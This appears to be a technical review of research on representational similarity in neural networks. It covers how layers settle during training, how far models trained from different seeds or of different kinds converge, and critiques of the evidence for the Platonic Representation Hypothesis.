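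Comparing a model with its own final checkpoint can give a very different answer from comparing it with other models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 training runs of Pythia models, with ten random seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training text. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. After about step 10,000 of 143,000, each model's answers kept moving closer to its own final answers, but agreement between seeds stayed at about 0.5 until the end.

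### Settling from the bottom up

In the 2017 study that introduced SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared every layer during training with the finished network. Layers near the input approached their final state first, and the others followed roughly in order, except for the very top layers.

They also tested whether the early layers needed any further training. In "Freeze Training", they froze the layers in order at evenly spaced times, so the first layer of a ten-layer network stopped changing after 10 percent of training. This saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. The early layers were evidently good enough by the time they were frozen, but they may have been good enough from the start. Freezing the first layer at its random initial weights would show how much it had learned in that first 10 percent.

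Morcos and colleagues found the same order in recurrent language models. They also found that a layer doesn't settle all at once. Many of the directions that CCA identifies kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. Directions that had stabilized early in training stayed stable, while the least stable ones soon lost any correlation with their earlier state. They regard the unstable directions as noise that the network doesn't need. A measure that counts all directions equally will therefore show a layer settling later than a measure that gives more weight to the important ones.

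The pattern also appears in transformers trained on text. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) reports that Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) replicated it on Pythia using CKA. ITDA's own test used a different measure. For each checkpoint and layer, the researchers built a dictionary by going through a set of texts and adding a token's activations whenever the existing entries reconstructed them poorly. The similarity of two checkpoints is the number of tokens in both dictionaries divided by the number in at least one.

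In Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, only the first two layers reached a similarity of 1 with their final state before training ended, both in the last third of training. At the second-to-last checkpoint, later layers were further from their final state than earlier ones. This supports the bottom-up order, but also means that most layers were still changing when training stopped. The measure may exaggerate how much they changed, because each new dictionary entry affects which tokens get added after it.

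### Why early layers might settle first

A layer's representation depends on its own weights and those of every layer below it, so lower layers can seem to settle first even when all layers are equally close to their final weights. Suppose that, at some checkpoint, each layer's own computation matches its final version with a score of 0.98, and that these scores multiply from layer to layer. The first layer's representation then scores 0.98, but the tenth layer's scores only 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. The top layers could be an exception because training pushes them directly towards the correct labels.

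Early layers may also have something simpler to learn. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and others on labels shuffled once and then kept fixed. The early layers were equally similar across all the networks. The researchers suggest that a network needs the same low-level detectors, such as edge detectors, whatever the labels are. If so, early layers can settle before the later ones have learned the task.

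A third possibility is that the early layers hardly change during training. The similarity that comes from the pixels is there before training, so these layers' CKA with their final state can be high from the first step. A curve that rises from 0.95 to 1 would then look like early settling. Researchers need to report the score at step 0 to distinguish the two cases.

The learning rate also affects when settling happens. van der Wal and colleagues trained linear probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, and measured the angle between probes from successive checkpoints. The angle grew until about step 1,000, levelled off, and shrank after step 10,000 to about 20 degrees. They note that the angle roughly followed the learning rate, which peaked around step 2,000 and then declined for the rest of training. Models may therefore settle late in training partly because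 each update becomes smaller. But the learning rate can't explain the order in which layers settle if all layers follow the same schedule.

### Exceptions to the bottom-up order

Sharon and Dar avoided the effect of the schedule by training for 4,000 epochs at a small constant learning rate. They compared each layer with itself at many pairs of epochs and divided training into three phases. The network first learns general features, then memorizes unusual or mislabelled images, and finally continues to train after fitting all its training images.

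Sharon and Dar found that the layers of their vision transformer changed together at the boundaries between these phases, rather than in sequence from the bottom up. They attribute this to the strong skip connections in vision transformers. The layers of the ResNet were much less synchronized.

The first layer of the ResNet trained with Adam shows why a high score can be misleading. It stayed close to its random start, moving slightly away and later back, so it seemed to have settled almost before training began. In the third phase, however, it was more similar to an untrained layer than to its own state at the epochs when the network did best on new images.

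Sharon and Dar also trained a linear probe on the first layer at each epoch and measured how often two probes gave the same answer. By this measure, the layer changed considerably more than it did by CKA, and its return to the random state was only temporary. The layer's final state may therefore differ from the random state in ways that matter for classification, even though the two are close by CKA.

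### When vision models become alike

All these results compare a network with itself. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared separately trained networks, mainly two ResNets and two VGGs trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Given the activations X and Y of two networks, they looked for the matrix M that minimizes

‖Y − MX‖²,

and scored the match by the correlation between MX and Y. They allowed M to be one of three things: a reordering of neurons, a rotation or reflection, or any matrix at all. They averaged the scores over five rounds of cross-validation, which prevents the more flexible maps from scoring highly just by fitting noise.

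Two copies of the same architecture matched best in their earliest layers and less well with depth, under all three kinds of map. The deeper layers of these networks are also wider, which makes a good map harder to estimate from the same number of images, so width may explain part of the decline. Using any matrix as the map gave only a slightly better match than using a rotation, so the copies differed mostly by a rotation and little in how they stretched the space.

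Even single neurons matched to some extent. For two ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the score when neurons were only reordered ranged from 0.72 in the best layer to 0.20 in the worst. When the researchers randomly rotated one network's axes, scores fell to between 0.58 and 0.15, so the axes are not completely arbitrary in these convolutional networks. Kapoor and colleagues found no comparable preference for particular axes in vision transformers.

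Most of the similarity between networks appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that it comes from the statistics of the images and the biases of the architecture rather than the final solution to the task. If so, this is a problem for contravariance theory, which holds that networks become alike because they have to solve a hard task. The early similarity fits better with the finding that wide networks of different sizes give nearly identical outputs early in training.

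But the timing doesn't establish the cause, because a network can learn a good deal about the task in one epoch. An epoch of ImageNet contains about 1.2 million labelled images, which is enough to learn, for example, how to tell animals from vehicles. The shuffled-label experiment of Morcos and colleagues is a better test, because the images and architecture stay the same while the labels change. In the early layers, the labels made no difference to how similar the networks were. In later layers, networks trained on true labels were much more alike than those trained on shuffled labels, even though the shuffled labels were the same for every network. Kapoor and colleagues' explanation therefore works well for early layers, but similarity in later layers also depends on whether the labels follow a pattern the network can learn.

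*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports a related pattern in weights. The researchers used weights from partway through training to try to reorder one network's neurons to match another's. This worked earlier in training for layers near the input than for deeper layers. In some versions of the test, though, the result depended mainly on the epoch and hardly at all on which layers they used.

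Kapoor and colleagues also compared ImageNet networks on 17 image datasets unlike the training data. Early layers remained closely matched, while deeper layers diverged in proportion to how unusual the images were. Two networks that match on ordinary photographs may thus have learned different rules that happen to give similar results on them. A study that compares networks only on such images will overestimate how similar their deeper layers are in general.

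### When Pythia comes to resemble Mamba

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used Pythia's checkpoints to find out when a transformer starts to resemble Mamba, a state-space model. They had no intermediate checkpoints for Mamba, so they compared Pythia at various stages with the fully trained Mamba. After 5,000 steps, or about 4 percent of training, Pythia was already about as similar to Mamba as it would ever be, as measured by nearest neighbours and CKA. It was also about as similar to Mamba as to its own final checkpoint.

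The overall shape of Pythia's representations took longer to develop. The share of variance in the first principal component and a measure of how evenly variance is spread over all directions stabilized only at about 25 percent of training. Effective rank rose and then fell. The 25 percent figure describes only when Pythia settles, but the global geometry of the finished Pythia and Mamba models still differs greatly.

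The early match might be less impressive if much of it comes from word identity, because a model can quickly learn to group identical words. Repeating the analysis while excluding identical words as neighbours would show whether more abstract similarities also appear this early. Checkpoints from Mamba could show whether both models pass through the same stages or whether Pythia reaches a state that Mamba reaches much later.

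### Four phases in the outputs of different seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds of each PolyPythias model size. They measured the difference between two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)],

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s as the next token. They averaged this over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text. A lower divergence means more similar predictions.

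| Phase | Training steps | Predictions of different seeds | What the models have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0–16 | Hardly change | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16–256 | Quickly become more alike | How common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256–2,000 | Quickly become less alike | How to start using context |
| Slow reconvergence | After 2,000 | Slowly become more alike in larger models | How to use context better |

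The seeds diverge even while each model is still improving. To see how this can happen, suppose "cat" and "dog" are equally likely to come next. At the start, two models spread their probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, so the divergence between them is zero, although each model's divergence from the truth is about 10. Later, one model gives "cat" 80 percent and "dog" 20 percent, while the other does the reverse. Each model's divergence from the truth has fallen to 0.22, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.83.

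In the last phase, larger models became alike faster and ended up more similar. The smallest models barely reconverged, and their predictions ended about as far apart as they had started. Models trained from different seeds were most alike on common words and function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they ended up less alike than before training.

Fehlauer and colleagues point out that the last phase begins at about the time models form induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence such as "Mary Smith". They suggest these heads may stabilize training. But the learning rate also stops rising at about step 2,000, and they acknowledge that this warm-up could affect the phases. Training the same models with a longer warm-up would separate the two explanations.

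These phases describe only the models' outputs. At step 0, for example, the predictions agree because no model has learned anything, and that agreement is little evidence about the hidden layers. The checkpoints are public, so researchers could test whether representations go through the same phases by computing mKNN between the seeds at each checkpoint.

### Stable trajectories and unstable runs

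van der Wal and colleagues did study representations, but they probed each seed separately. The probes began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000, with very similar curves across seeds. The curves also had an average correlation of 0.99 across model sizes. van der Wal and colleagues conclude that representations remain similar across seeds. What they measured is weaker than that: the seeds make the same information readable at the same time, but they could still arrange it differently. Learning curves that all rise and then flatten will also correlate strongly in almost any case.

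Only two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, were outliers in final accuracy. Both had sudden spikes in their training loss. The researchers sorted the checkpoints into five states according to statistics of the weights, such as their size and variance. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers returned to an earlier state. The outliers began to deviate from the stable runs long before their accuracy fell, but predicting a run's final accuracy still required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

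Unstable runs are a problem for any comparison that uses one run per model, because a single bad seed could look like an effect of size. They also affect the results on the four phases. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so four of their ten pairs of 410-million-parameter models include an outlier. If anything, this probably made the largest models look less alike, so the difference in similarity between them and smaller models may be greater than reported.

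### Features that move between layers

A score for a whole layer can't show whether a feature has disappeared or moved to another layer. Järve and colleagues therefore followed individual features while a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the class token at each layer and checkpoint, then looked for features that responded to the same images at other layers and epochs. A feature "migrates" if it becomes easiest to detect at a different layer during training.

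Features mostly moved towards the input, and mainly early in training. For example, many features found around layers 3 to 5 after the first epoch moved to around layers 1 to 3. In the regions with the most movement, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. At most 4 percent of features from any layer and epoch moved deeper.

Features that move between layers during training can affect measurements of both settling and similarity between models. If a wheel detector moves from layer 5 to layer 3, comparing layer 5 with its final state may show a large change, although the network can still detect wheels. Two networks could also have the same detector at different depths, so comparing them at the same layer would understate their similarity. Because CKA gives most weight to a few high-variance directions, smaller features can also appear or disappear while a layer's score stays high.

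Järve and colleagues also found that features in deeper layers stabilized earlier and more strongly than those in shallow layers, the reverse of the bottom-up order. This may be partly because they tracked only the class token. In the larger vision transformers examined in 2021, that token passed through the first half of the network mostly unchanged, so it may contain few reliable features in the early layers. Tracking the patch tokens as well would test this. The study also covers only one architecture with supervised training, and it follows features within a run, so it doesn't show whether separately trained networks move the same features at the same time.

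## Whether similarity grows with capability

Checkpoints show how similarity changes within a training run, while the Platonic hypothesis is about how it differs between weaker and stronger models. Huh and colleagues expect representations to become more similar as models become more capable, even when the models learn from different kinds of data. They expect these representations to converge towards a shared statistical model of the world.

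They reported two trends. For the first, they tested 78 vision models on a benchmark of varied image tasks, grouped the models by average score, and measured mKNN within each group on photographs of scenes. Models in the high-scoring groups shared more neighbours with one another than models in the low-scoring groups did. However, the set included untrained networks, and the models' objectives varied along with their architectures. The high-scoring models may therefore also have been built in more similar ways.

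"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. It measured a language model's capability as 1 minus the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode web text, so better prediction gives a higher score. The overlap between the language models' representations and those of vision models rose roughly linearly with this score. Language models that overlapped more with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

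The highest overlap was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences, but they expect the overlap to stay below 1 because a caption contains less information than a picture. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the overlap.

### Capability, size, compute and data

According to the hypothesis, larger models and more diverse data and tasks make representations more similar, but the graphs plot similarity against performance. These factors usually rise together. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a larger model trained on more text uses more compute.

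Some comparisons partly separate the effects of parameters, data and compute. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of the same text, so a larger Pythia model has more parameters and used more compute, but no more data. Later checkpoints of a single model used more data and compute with the same number of parameters. Models from different developers can differ in all three, and in data quality.

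Larger models are also not always more capable. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested language models on 800 reasoning problems. A Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters got 64.8 percent right, while a Qwen model with 14 billion got 51.0 percent. Adversarial training made ImageNet networks more similar but less accurate, so similarity doesn't always rise with performance either. A trend across public models is therefore evidence that similarity and capability are correlated, but not that capability causes similarity.

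### What calibration leaves

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image-text comparison on 204 pairs of models, matching each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision transformers. They correlated each similarity measure with the capability of the language model, before and after calibrating the scores against shuffled pairings. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch that remains after the best rotation. For mKNN, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

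They conclude that the trend in global measures largely disappears. The calibrated CKA scores have a correlation of 0.45, but the 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models. With 12 independent points, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the scores are compatible with a weak trend or none.

Gröger and colleagues also used a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close points. Like ordinary CKA, it depends on distances, and after calibration it showed no similarity between vision and language models. They therefore propose that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

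Comparing language models with video encoders gave the same contrast between CKA and mKNN, but mKNN clearly rose with language-model capability only for the two larger video encoders. The smaller ones had low overlap with every language model, so a weak model on one side of a comparison can evidently hide a trend on the other.

### Which points are linked, and how far apart they are

mKNN is local and considers only which points are linked, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why only mKNN keeps its trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates the two with a two-by-two design that compares links and distances at both the local and the global scale.

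The local measure of links is mKNN. The global measure uses a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs with the smallest total length of links. The algorithm goes through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and links each pair unless earlier links already connect them. With n inputs, each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that appear in both models' trees.

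To include distance, the study multiplies each shared link by a weight,

w = exp(−|log(d_X / d_Y)| / τ),

where d_X and d_Y are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in that model. A small τ demands close agreement. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

The earlier one-neuron example shows how the four measures differ. Model A places a whale, a cat, a dog and a lorry at 0, 2, 3 and 15, and model B places them at 0, 12, 13 and 15. Both trees link whale to cat, cat to dog and dog to lorry. The cat-dog link is the same length in both models, but each of the other two links is six times as long in one model as in the other.

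| | Links only | Links and distances (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Local (one nearest neighbour) | 1 | 0.58 |
| Global (spanning tree) | 1 | 0.44 |

On the same 204 pairs of real models, calibrated tree overlap rose with capability much as mKNN did. The two measures ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. When the measures also required distances to agree, the local and global scores fell by similar proportions. At τ = 0.1, 39 percent of the local score and 35 percent of the global score remained. At τ = 0.01, about 6 percent of each remained.

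The formula itself causes some of this fall, as the paper acknowledges. More informatively, the rise with model size also weakened as τ decreased, in both vision and language families. The same pattern appeared with a different definition of distance and in 143 pairs of video and language models.

The spanning tree is less global than the paper suggests. If no two distances are equal, the tree includes every input's link to its nearest neighbour, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links among the 1,024 inputs are nearest-neighbour links. This helps explain why the two measures agree so closely. Separately scoring the long links between distant groups of inputs would be a better test of global structure.

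The distances may also agree better than the low scores suggest. If the differences in log length have an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.17, the formula predicts that 85, 37 and 6 percent of the local score will remain at τ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The study's measured values were 86, 39 and 6 percent. Distances to shared neighbours may therefore typically differ by a little under a fifth. This agreement could still be no better than chance, because distances to near neighbours often vary little.

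The strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, provides little evidence about the trend. Two models with an overlap of 0.135 share about 1,380 neighbour links. At the estimated mismatch, the weights of these links would add up to less than one full link, so a few coincidences could determine the score.

### Larger comparison sets

Both of these studies used 1,024 image-caption pairs for their main tests, so each input's ten neighbours made up about 1 percent of the set, which makes mKNN a coarse test. *Back into Plato's Cave* enlarged the set to 15 million pairs, and the share of inputs with the same single nearest neighbour in DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 5.8 percent to 0.1 percent.

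By comparison, agreement between two vision models or two language models fell at most twofold. The language control was a fairly easy test, because it compared two sizes of OpenLLaMA. The vision control, which compared DINOv2 with CLIP, is more convincing because the models have different objectives and training data.

The drop also appeared with other models and when the best pair of layers was chosen again at each set size. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores, but they still fell as the set grew.

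The capability trend also depends on the number of neighbours. With a million pairs and ten neighbours, stronger language models no longer had clearly more overlap with DINOv2. The trend returned with 10,000 neighbours, which is again 1 percent of the set. The original trend therefore holds for coarse groups but not for fine distinctions.

Another test on ImageNet used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to find which parts of the representations agree. With only the three largest principal components of each representation, RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. Including the other components lowered it to 0.55 but hardly changed the agreement among vision models or among language models. The smaller components therefore contain structure that models of the same kind share, but that vision and language models do not share with each other.

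Making captions longer stopped increasing the similarity between vision and language models after about 100 to 250 words. *Back into Plato's Cave* concludes that the models organize details differently and are not merely missing information. That is plausible, but averaging a language model's vectors over hundreds of words could also blur the details. Testing separate sentences about individual parts of a picture would help distinguish the two explanations.

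mKNN can also fall when the models' geometry has not changed. In another experiment, the researchers added up to 12 generated images per caption. Overlap fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The added images became one another's nearest neighbours, but they all shared one caption, so the language model had no matching group. Near-copies in web collections could have a similar effect, although the researchers removed duplicates before enlarging the main set.

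### Newer language models

*Back into Plato's Cave* also tested whether the original trend predicts the similarity of later models. The researchers fitted a line to 19 language models from the 2024 study and applied it to 36 newer ones, using the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. They scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (squared prediction errors) / (squared deviations from the mean).

A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value means that simply guessing the average would have worked better.

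| Measure of capability | R², original models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

On the last four benchmarks, newer models scored higher without overlapping more with DINOv2. Instruction tuning doesn't explain this, because newer models without it also departed from the line. The positive results on Wikitext and HellaSwag are fragile, since R² was negative on both when the researchers tested untuned and tuned models separately in a somewhat larger set. With calibrated CKA and RSA, R² was negative on all six benchmarks.

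The results suggest similarity has levelled off, but the test had other limits that could produce a plateau. Each comparison paired the language models with a version of DINOv2, and a fixed vision model may match a language model only up to a point. The captions were also short. Longer machine-written captions for the same images all scored higher, with CKA as high as 0.82. Repeating the test with detailed captions and newer vision models would show whether the plateau comes from the language models.

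The largest models in this test have 70 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2025. Usama and Chang's largest has 72 billion. DeepSeek-V3, one of the open models in the study of number embeddings, has 671 billion, although it uses only some of them for each token. The strongest systems of late 2026 are at least about a year newer than the models in this test, but their size is harder to compare because their developers publish neither the weights nor the parameter counts. A plateau among models of up to 70 billion parameters doesn't establish whether similarity levels off in those systems.

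### Accuracy and similarity in vision models

The link between performance and similarity also depends on the images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared CKA with the difference in accuracy for pairs of models drawn from 64 vision models. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations. On ImageNet, the relationship was weak, and many pairs of highly accurate models had dissimilar representations. On specialized datasets, such as medical images, it was consistently weak.

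The difference in accuracy between two models doesn't quite test the Platonic hypothesis, because two poor models can also have equal accuracy. The pairs of accurate but dissimilar models are more relevant. They contradict the idea that good performance on ImageNet requires one particular representation, though they don't rule out a higher average similarity among strong models. However, Mahner and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's ImageNet accuracy and how widely other models shared its dimensions.

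Similarity also depends on the images used to measure it. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the representations of four vision transformers to match one another as closely as possible, then measured how far each model's representation of an image was from the group's average. Similarity between vision and language models was up to twice as high for images that the vision models represented similarly as for images they represented differently.

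Selecting images this way could favour the vision models that took part in the selection. But disagreement among three of the models predicted how far the fourth would deviate, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.43, so disagreement depends partly on the image. A capability trend is therefore easiest to interpret when researchers test every model on the same images, and they should repeat the test on images that models tend to disagree on.

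### Shared neurons become more numerous but less common

Comparing single neurons gives a different view of scaling. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. They recorded every neuron in the feedforward layers of two models and counted a pair, one neuron from each model, as shared if each was the neuron in its own model whose activity correlated most strongly with the other's.

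One study compared language models with up to 30 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens, and vision models with up to 5 billion parameters on 50,000 generated images. The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, so the fraction that are shared is about 40 percent as large. Untrained networks had few shared neurons and no consistent trend.

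Shared neurons also became more selective as models grew. In language models, their output weights concentrated more on a few words, while those of other neurons did not. In vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron responded to one coherent feature, based on the images that activated it most. The proportion judged coherent rose among shared neurons and fell among the rest. Shared neurons in larger Pythia models also responded more often to code and mathematics, even though all the Pythia models were trained on the same mix of data.

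Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for neurons. The feature of rank r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1, and sᵣ is how cleanly a single neuron represents it. The network maximizes

Σᵣ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN,

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings little benefit. The solution is sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. Adding up the sᵣ shows that the budget grows as r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons.

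In this account, larger networks give more features their own neurons and represent them more cleanly, but most neurons still mix several features, and each network mixes them differently. The observed exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2, but the theory does not predict β, so it could have fitted any exponent below 1.

The falling share may also come partly from the matching rule. In a larger model, several neurons may respond to nearly the same feature, but only one of them can be a given neuron's best match. The untrained networks show that having more candidates doesn't by itself create the rise in the number of shared neurons, but they don't show whether the matching rule lowers the share. The falling share is consistent with the rise in mKNN, because two layers with different axes can have the same neighbourhoods without any matching neurons.

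### Similar representations and different reasoning

Usama and Chang tested whether models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 14 language models 200 problems each from GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and later added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. They computed CKA on the vector at the last token of the problem. They divided each model into two stages at the first layer from which a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct.

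CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode problems similarly but solve them differently. They also found higher CKA on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), the opposite of what one would expect if success made models more similar. This gap barely changed when they added the two largest models.

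The gap between hard and easy problems varies by benchmark. It was 0.110 for ARC, 0.084 for TruthfulQA and 0.007 for HellaSwag, and it reversed to −0.122 for GSM8K. These four gaps average 0.020, much less than the 0.067 for all problems combined. Some of the combined gap may therefore arise because the hard and easy problems come from different mixes of benchmarks.

The scores are also hard to interpret because the CKA is uncalibrated, and the models' width of thousands of neurons can inflate it when they are compared on only 800 problems. Untrained models had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which width does not inflate, was also higher for the untrained models (0.592 against 0.435). Similar wording or formatting may be enough to give untrained networks similar neighbourhoods. High similarity in the early stage is therefore weak evidence that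 the models learned to represent the problems in the same way.

The low similarity in the later stage is more interesting, but it is hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 that the paper also reports for "deep" layers, unless the later stage consists mostly of the very last layers. Those layers prepare the next token, and the models use different vocabularies, so the models could diverge there even after solving a problem in the same way. The study did not compare the steps the models took to reach their answers. Doing so on problems with several valid solutions would test the claim about reasoning directly.
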